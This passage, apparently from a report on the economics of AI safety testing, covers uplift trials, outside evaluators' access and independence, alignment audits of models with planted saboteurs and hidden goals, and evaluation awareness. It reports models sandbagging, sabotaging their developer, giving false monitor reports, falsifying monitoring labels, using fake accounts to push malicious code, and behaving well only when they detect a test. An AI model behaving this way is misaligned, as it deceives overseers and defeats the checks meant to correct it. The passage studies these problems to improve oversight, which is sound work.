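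Even with two trials a year, the newest evidence could concern models that were available nearly nine months earlier. Suppose each trial lasts eight weeks and takes another four to analyse. A trial that starts on 1 January reports in late March, and the next, starting on 1 July, reports in late September. Until that second report, the newest results cover only models available on 1 January. By then, a developer that releases a new version every eight weeks would have released four or five more.

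The METR post also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers would keep recruiting participants as new models come out. This would shorten the gap but leave fewer participants for each model. If 153 people joined every six months and developers released three models in that time, about 25 people would try each one. At Active Site's success rates, one or two of them would finish. Researchers would have to compare progress on single steps, as Hong and colleagues did, because differences in completion rates would be almost entirely due to chance.

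The proposal assumes that a release can be at least partly reversed. If a trial finds that a model on sale gives dangerous help, the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. The METR author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are very high or the next trial is too far away. The developer also needs working safeguards ready, since classifiers for biology probably took teams of engineers months to build.

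None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers cannot recall the copies or force users to keep the safeguards. They could wait for a trial before releasing, which at Active Site's pace means a delay of at least eight weeks. Or they could rely on an earlier trial of a closed model at least as capable as theirs, if its participants used the model without safeguards, as Active Site's did. But this second option works only for open models behind the frontier, and someone might still retrain one to be better at biology than the closed model.

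### Money or people

The METR author argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people good at operations, and that cost matters less. The author also says that Active Site is hiring, which is a reason for some caution about this claim, but other evidence supports it. Ten of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on only one uplift study. If each new trial has a mostly inexperienced team, it will take longer than necessary.

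Academic researchers see it differently. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The main barriers to research with human participants were time, funding and access to participants. Both claims can be true, because about 70% of those surveyed worked at universities, where $1.9 million is a very large grant, though it is a small expense for a frontier developer. The METR author proposes trials that AI companies fund together or government institutes run, which would move the cost to organizations that can afford it.

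Money would matter more in trials with experts. The METR author thinks these should begin soon because some of the worst scenarios involve skilled teams. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and their time costs more. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had to study law students because lawyers were too expensive. If 153 specialists attended all 156 hours of a trial like Active Site's at $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2.4 million, more than the entire original trial cost.

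## Arranging tests by outside organisations

Outside testers do much the same work as a developer's own staff, but they cannot start until the developer gives them access to the model. Arranging access takes time on both sides, and some of the arrangements must be repeated for each new version. Giving access is also largely voluntary, so the developer decides how much the testers see and for how long.

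### What a tester needs

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and to versions with and without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its programming agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The table lists what an outside tester generally needs for a full evaluation and what each item costs the tester and the developer.

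| What the tester needs | Cost to the developer | Cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of the model | Staff time to set up access; risk of a leak before launch | Debugging an unfamiliar connection; results may not fit the final model |
| A version without safeguards | Tight security around a more dangerous model | Equally tight security of its own |
| Enough usage | Computing power just before a launch | Delay if the limit is low; a bill if the usage is not free |
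| Data protection | A system that keeps no copy of the tests; legal work | Secrecy rules for staff; legal review before publishing |
| Reasoning traces | Risk of revealing its methods to competitors | Time to read them |

Low usage limits can waste much of a short testing period. According to Axios, researchers often have to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they cannot finish large tests before the release. METR's time-horizon measurement, for example, takes about 1,000 runs. If each run used 115,000 tokens, the average on Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard, and a developer allowed 40,000 tokens a minute, the measurement would take two days, or ten if five testers shared the connection equally.

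A developer saves little money by setting a low limit on outside testers' use of its model, since METR's runs would cost about $32,000 even at the leaderboard's highest price. More likely, the developer is short of computing capacity before a launch, or nobody there has made the testers a priority.

Testers need to see a model's reasoning because a capable model might hide its abilities. METR's founder Beth Barnes said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a model may write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, it could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and decide to do a mediocre job, and its score would look the same as that of a weaker model trying its best. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the reasoning directly to look for deliberate underperformance.

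METR needs developers not to store its private test tasks, and developers need METR to keep unannounced models secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. That restriction probably makes it harder to bring in colleagues when an evaluation falls behind.

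Testers also have to defend themselves against attackers. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small organisation has to pay for good security however many models it tests.

### Three kinds of outside work

In an independent evaluation, one of OpenAI's three kinds of outside safety assessment, an outside team uses its own methods to assess an ability or risk. OpenAI arranged several for GPT-5, covering long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. These evaluations require the most access of the three kinds, and testers have to repeat much of the work for each model.

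In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods and reasoning instead of running the tests themselves. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Its staff retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations. The process took several weeks. OpenAI changed the retraining in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

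The remaining kind is the expert probing described earlier. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of biology experts judged how much more the model would help a novice than an expert like themselves.

METR has been moving from evaluating models towards reviewing developers' own risk reports. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluation reports since 2023. Nine date from 2025 and only two, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, from 2026. The list leaves out shorter assessments, such as the one of Mythos 5.1. Over the same period, METR published more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too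 small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

METR also assesses whole companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR considers these periodic assessments much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned models than assessing each model at its release. They also cost less per model when releases speed up, because one assessment covers everything a company is running at the time. But the results are somewhat old when they appear. METR did this assessment in February and March and published it in May.

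### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but was giving testers only days to test o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise the article, and City AM adds that some testers had less than a week.

Most of the criticism came from unnamed people, including the tester who called the pace "reckless" and a former technical employee who objected to OpenAI testing unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, instead of the version it released. City AM names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, but his complaint was that no law makes companies tell the public what their models can do.

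OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Axios published similar complaints 15 months later from some testers, again unnamed, who said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios gives no source for its statement about shared connections. Testers have good reasons to stay anonymous, since they sign non-disclosure agreements and want access to the next model. But without names, outsiders can't tell which developers they mean or how common the problem is.

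The testing periods companies have published are longer. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which Google reported giving outside groups "a number of weeks" with an early version.

| Model | Time for testing | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times |
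| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | "A number of weeks" | Google |
| o3 (2025) | Days, sometimes less than a week | Financial Times, from unnamed people |
| Several models (2026) | Days instead of weeks in some cases | Axios, from unnamed testers |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Up to 36 days for four private firms | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 10 business days for METR | Anthropic |

The figures do not show a steady decline, and they may not all measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 seems to be the whole period in which anyone was testing it, whereas the figure for o3 is the time individual testers had.

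OpenAI's explanation is partly right, because running an existing test takes less time than developing a new one. METR's list of evaluations begins with GPT-4 and an early Claude model in March 2023, when the field had few established methods. Testers now have large sets of tasks and software that can run hundreds of them at once.

However, better preparation cannot make up for a testing period of only a few days. METR's time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, even though METR built the tasks long ago and its staff have run them on dozens of models. Someone with five days would have to skip part of the process, most likely the search for cheating, the problem that made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. Preparation also helps less with open-ended work such as looking for new jailbreaks. Two weeks may be enough to repeat a familiar automated test, but other kinds of testing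 will produce shallow results if developers allow only the same two weeks.

More time before release is not always safer. Barnes argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company can withdraw a model it sells through its own service, and that outside experts can examine a public model and raise the alarm. During a long delay, the company could be using a dangerous model internally without anyone outside knowing. Her argument does not apply to open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw once they are released.

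### Staff and money

Outside testers need enough staff to make use of a longer testing period. METR made eight additions to its public list of time horizons between 3 February and 8 May 2026, then none for at least three months. In August it still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, the three models it had named in May. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, though its saturated tasks were probably part of the reason. Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements in November, which changed the list.

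Money has become less of a constraint for METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, or $15 million in all. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times that estimate, though some of the money may be for later years.

Staff are harder to get. Barnes has explained that METR has to compete with frontier companies for researchers who might otherwise work there. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from METR's side that it and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. According to the statement, these groups cannot run all the evaluations that companies and governments request, so some of the shortage of testing comes from the testers' own limited capacity.

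A newer arrangement uses even more staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR lists about two dozen technical staff on its website, so placing six people in each of the four companies it assessed in early 2026 would take nearly all of them.

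The cost of embedding teams of evaluators depends on how many companies there are, not how many models they release. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, a team of six costs $3 million a year. That is about $333,000 per version if the company releases nine versions in a year, and about $167,000 if it releases 18, though each version then gets half as much attention.

### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Union. The UK institute also runs its own tests.

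METR accepts free tokens from the developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This makes it less dependent on the developers than it would be if they paid it, but a developer that stopped providing tokens would set back METR's other work as well as the evaluation of its own models.

Other testers, such as Trajectory Labs, work for a fee. They can be quicker to arrange, but they may lose a customer if they are too critical. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the results reduces the pressure to be lenient, but the company still chooses whom to hire next time.

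### Independence when access is voluntary

A tester that takes no money from AI developers can still lose access to their models. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this led to short testing periods and limited connections. Because Chan had left METR, he probably had less to lose by being named than testers who spoke to Axios anonymously.

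Contracts also give developers control over what assessors can publish. OpenAI has the right to review assessors' publications, and its standard terms require them to keep confidential anything they learn from an unreleased model. This requirement generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover results from the public version. An assessor may therefore be freer to publish a finding after the release than before it, when the finding could still change the decision to release the model.

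OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR informally understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

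Anthropic has used a similar right. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

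Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic could take away any authority it has, and it is too close to the company. As evidence of this closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. He compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated.

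Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this by barring people who review its risk reports, and their superiors, from having a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone there. The policy does not rule out friendship, which is probably the most common tie in such a small field. It also does not change who can end the arrangement, which seems to be Gyges's best point.

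Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing testing groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Replacing these groups with more distant ones would be difficult because few people outside the companies and their circle know how to test a frontier model.

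### Rules on outside review

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it sells and some that only its staff use. Outside reviewers get an almost unredacted copy within a week of the board receiving the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving their copy. They can write what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

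An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request a review. Anthropic has commissioned other reviews voluntarily.

Even 30 days is more than half of the average 54 days between Anthropic's main releases in 2026. The review can finish after a release, though, because it assesses a report rather than a model. At nine versions a year, each report would cover two to five new versions.

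The reviews have taken from four weeks to more than nine. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 after 29 days. Its two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the reviews covered models that Anthropic had begun to replace.

In Europe, charities were paying for tests that a public regulator needed. The AI Act provides for independent audits, but the AI Office has struggled to prepare for enforcement. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, judged that the office lacked the capacity to enforce the standards on manipulation by AI models. It recommended $500,000 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit developing tests for the office, and $200,000 for Apart Research, which was running a six-month project on the same subject.

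### Whether outside tests duplicate work

Developers could object that outsiders mostly repeat tests the company has already run. This is fair for some automated tests, because a second team that runs the same benchmark on the same model will usually get a similar score. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss partly to avoid repeating similar work. For such tests, a developer short of time could reasonably publish its data and let outsiders check a sample.

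Outside organisations add more when they bring their own methods. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points.

METR has had similar results from attacking the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its researchers spent three weeks on Anthropic's system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar success. The two projects took about nine person-weeks in total. Since a monitoring system can watch many models, a developer does not have to pay for this kind of test with every release.

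## Auditing a model's goals and inner workings

The monitoring systems that METR attacked are meant to catch AI agents that misbehave in use. In an alignment audit, auditors look for the same kind of behaviour before release. One genuine success in a capability test is enough to show that a model can do something. Auditors, however, need to find out what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives users, hides a goal or works against its developer. No list of tasks covers that, because a model may behave well in every situation the auditors thought of and badly in one they missed.

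Suppose a model sabotages one in 1,000 of the programming jobs it does for its own developer and behaves well everywhere else. An audit of 2,100 conversations that includes only 105 such jobs has a 90% chance of missing the sabotage. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort guessing where a problem might be.

### From scenario to report

The best-documented auditing tool is Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025 for anyone to use. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

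People start by writing scenarios, such as one in which the model receives private information that could clear someone's name. This work does not grow with the number of models tested. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), most of the time goes into thinking up a wide range of situations. The staff then draft instructions, drop the redundant ones and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. They read the resulting conversations and rewrite the instructions where the test went wrong. Petri's January 2026 version added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181.

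An auditor model then takes a scenario and plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse. In the January comparison, two auditor models each ran all 181 scenarios once on every model, and three judges scored the results, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios tempt a model to misbehave.

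People then read the most worrying transcripts, researchers examine the model's internal activity, and the developer writes up the findings. The developer also uses the conclusions in its wider case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that the models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about.

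The computing is probably cheap. Anthropic's own version of Petri produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. If each transcript cost $1.84, the average for a run on the agent leaderboard described earlier, they would cost about $3,900 in total. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 350 hours and cost $35,000 to $70,000 at $100 to $200 an hour. Reading only the 200 highest-scoring ones would take about 33 hours and cost $3,300 to $6,700.

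### Blind tests of human auditors

Developers can check whether audits work by running one on a model they deliberately gave a flaw. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged several teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model.

The experiment also showed how scarce the labour is. People cannot take the same test again once they know the answer, and auditors differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* concluded that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results was close to impossible, and warned that people working without AI help might be unable to keep up as the number of models grew.

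In a later paper, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two harmless models for comparison. They ran Petri on all five with the settings of a real pre-release audit. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

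He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

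Two hours for five models is only 24 minutes each, but a real audit would take longer. Bowman knew what kind of flaw to look for, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide it. He also did not have to follow up the warning signs in the harmless models, as he would have before a release. The result is good evidence that an experienced person can catch a crude saboteur quickly, but it gives little reassurance about a model that makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues say their current agents do not investigate that kind of sabotage well.

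### Agents that audit on their own

An AI agent can take the same blind test hundreds of times because each copy starts without the answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave an investigator agent the hidden-goal challenge that the human teams had attempted. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

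In *AuditBench*, the largest test so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then investigated them.

| Study | What the auditor had to do | Success |
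|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find a hidden goal, one agent | 13% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find the same goal, many agents combined | 42% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Build a test that detects a given behaviour | 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find ten planted behaviours by holding many conversations | 7 of 10 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | Spot three saboteurs, agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | Spot the same saboteurs, agent and one person | 3 of 3 |
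| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | Name a hidden behaviour, using ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | Name a hidden behaviour, with the best tool | 58.0% |

Agents did best when told which behaviour to test for. They did much worse at finding an unknown flaw, which is the main purpose of an audit.

The best set-up on AuditBench had a helper model write many varied openings of a text for the audited model to continue, which can reveal things the audited model hides when answering as an assistant. This found 87% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The advantage largely disappeared for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. A flaw that arises by accident in real training might resemble those in either group, or neither.

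Each investigation ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens. At the leaderboard's average of $16 per million tokens, those tokens cost 40 cents, plus the cost of running the tools and the audited model. Investigations are therefore cheap to repeat, which helps catch flaws that the agent finds only some of the time. Using ordinary chat, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs. If every run had that chance, the agent would detect it at least once in five runs 79% of the time.

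However, Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent make ten guesses per run and counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Five runs on a real model would give up to 50 guesses, and nobody would know which were right. If a researcher needed an hour to check each guess, checking all 50 would take more than a working week, although the computing would have cost a few dollars. Success rates on planted flaws leave out this checking time because the researchers already know the answer.

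### Reading the model's internals

Talking to a model may not reveal a flaw it conceals, so auditors also use interpretability, which means reading what the model represents internally. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A steering vector is a pattern of activity, computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, that auditors add to the model's processing to push its behavior in a certain direction. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe internal activity in plain words.

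Each of these tools is built for a particular model. A steering vector from the middle of Llama 3.3 has no meaning inside Claude, whose internal activity is organised differently. Auditors can compute a new vector with fairly little compute by running the same contrasting prompts through the next model. For autoencoders and oracles, researchers have to train new versions and then check that their readings can be trusted. Further training of the same model is less disruptive. Sheshadri and colleagues used existing autoencoders on their 56 retrained versions of Llama, although the autoencoders helped very little.

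Anthropic now uses interpretability on a large scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored its findings. The post also quotes corresponding scores for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore had to get its tools working on four models released within 16 weeks. Software did the reviewing, so the extra labour per model is mostly in preparing and checking the tools.

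It is unclear how much interpretability tools add. In 2025 Anthropic found that interpretability and a search of the training data were key to solving the hidden-goal challenge. On AuditBench, tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples, and the best tools that did not use the internals did better overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often underused the tools or could not tell a real signal from noise. Skilled people might get more out of them, but that would add to the human labour that agents were supposed to save.

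Anthropic promises in its current policy on severe risks that its alignment assessments will "meaningfully" include interpretability, so it cannot easily drop this work for a model released soon after another.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, is a problem for audits in particular. Recognizing a capability test does not help a model do a task it is unable to do, but recognizing an audit lets a model pass by behaving well only while it is watched.

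*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee were weakening. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure repeated in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months.

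A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

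The evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions.

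peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a result that looks contradictory. Adding one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the change was only from 57% to 53%. The added line may explain the difference from OpenAI's result, because it hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that there was one. The post describes a couple of days' work on one obvious trap, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5.2's behaviour in general. But it is a reason not to assume that a result about awareness in one model holds for the next.

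Evaluation awareness raises the cost of an audit in several ways. The simplest remedy is to throw out transcripts in which awareness affected the model's choices. At Anthropic's rate of 43%, auditors would have to produce about 3,700 transcripts to get 2,100 usable ones. If they threw out every transcript in which the model even considered that it might be in a test, they would need 52,500 at the UK institute's rate. The remaining transcripts would also be unrepresentative, since they would come from the scenarios that least resembled a test.

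Auditors can instead make the scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a new version if one looks implausible. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37% and the rewriting alone by 22%. But the changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A transcript in which the model missed the opportunity is not evidence of good behaviour, so auditors need more transcripts to learn the same amount.

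Petri's third version has an add-on that uses the product's real instructions and scaffold. This should make the test much harder for the model to recognise, but auditors have to update the add-on whenever the product changes. Anthropic has also developed a measure of how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real use, which adds another check to run on each model version.

The remaining option is to measure the effect of awareness by running the same scenarios with and without a cue that they are a test. This at least doubles the number of runs, and rare behaviours require many more. By a standard approximation, detecting a drop as large as Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%, takes about 30 runs of each kind, while detecting a drop from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 of each. At $1.84 a run, the larger test costs about $5,500 for a single behaviour. A frontier developer can afford that, but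 someone also has to design the cues and make sure the model notices them.

Without such measurements, experts can disagree about what caused an improvement. During a test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training could have improved, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested.

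That incident is also a reason not to excuse a model's bad behaviour when it thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure whatever the model believes about its surroundings. This advice saves money when a model behaves badly, because auditors do not have to argue about its beliefs, but it does not help them interpret good behaviour.

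Auditors can also search records of what models did when nobody was studying their alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 750,000 hours. At an assumed one cent per transcript, Claude's reviews would have cost $92,000.

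The search found no other cases as serious. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, which influenced that judgement more than simulated conversations did.

### AI auditors with the same flaws

If one Claude model audits another, both may have learned the same bad habits, and the auditor may miss them or choose not to report them. A commenter on Anthropic's 2025 post asked whether a misaligned model would report misalignment in its successor, and suggested testing this by having the models with planted flaws audit copies of themselves.

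Some evidence supports this worry. In the sabotage experiment, one of the two supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers misbehaving, including one in which a model falsified labels for an AI monitoring system. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, the people judging the evidence should consider that a model may have manipulated it. Anthropic's August Risk Report nevertheless includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but is poor evidence about Claude's own honesty.

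*ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing auditors make models look safer than they are, because they either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the tested model to do harmful work. It instead has the auditor role-play someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

Developers can mix models from different companies, as Anthropic did in January when it used judges from itself, Google and OpenAI. This costs little and should catch flaws that only one company's models have. It works less well for flaws shared across companies, and Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other providers. Companies can also audit each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, though this takes staff time at both companies. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. This makes the tool more independent but does not change which models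 do the auditing.

Planted flaws show whether an auditor can find a problem, but the auditor might still not report a flaw that it shares. The commenter's experiment would test that more directly and would not cost much, since several sets of flawed models already exist.

The remaining safeguard is for people to read transcripts themselves. Bowman caught two saboteurs that way, but he relied on a judge model to rank what he read. If the judge had shared the flaw and scored the incriminating transcripts low, he would probably never have seen them. Reading a random sample avoids this problem but takes more work. If 1% of the transcripts show the flaw, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% requires about 300 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading for every model version.

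## Carrying test results over from one model to the next

Fifty hours of transcript reading is a cost that a developer would rather pay once for several versions than again for each one. It can do that if an old test result still applies to a new model. Suppose a developer tested model A in January and wants to release model B in March without repeating the tests. Its argument would run as follows:

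1. Model A was safe enough to release.
2. Model B is no more capable than A in the respects that matter for the danger in question.
3. B has the same safeguards as A, and people will use it in the same ways.
4. The January result therefore holds for B.

Testing B again would tell the developer very little if the premises are true. But any of them could be false, and which ones are more likely to be false depends on the kind of update.

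### Where the argument breaks

An older model that was judged safe enough at release can later turn out not to be. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in its August Risk Report, citing cybersecurity incidents. If the safety assessment of a later version had relied on the lower estimate, it would have been based on a judgement that Anthropic no longer held.

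The claim about capability depends on the words "in the respects that matter". Anthropic judged Model 2, an internal model it does not plan to release, only slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of that gain would not have shown up in a comparison of general ability alone.

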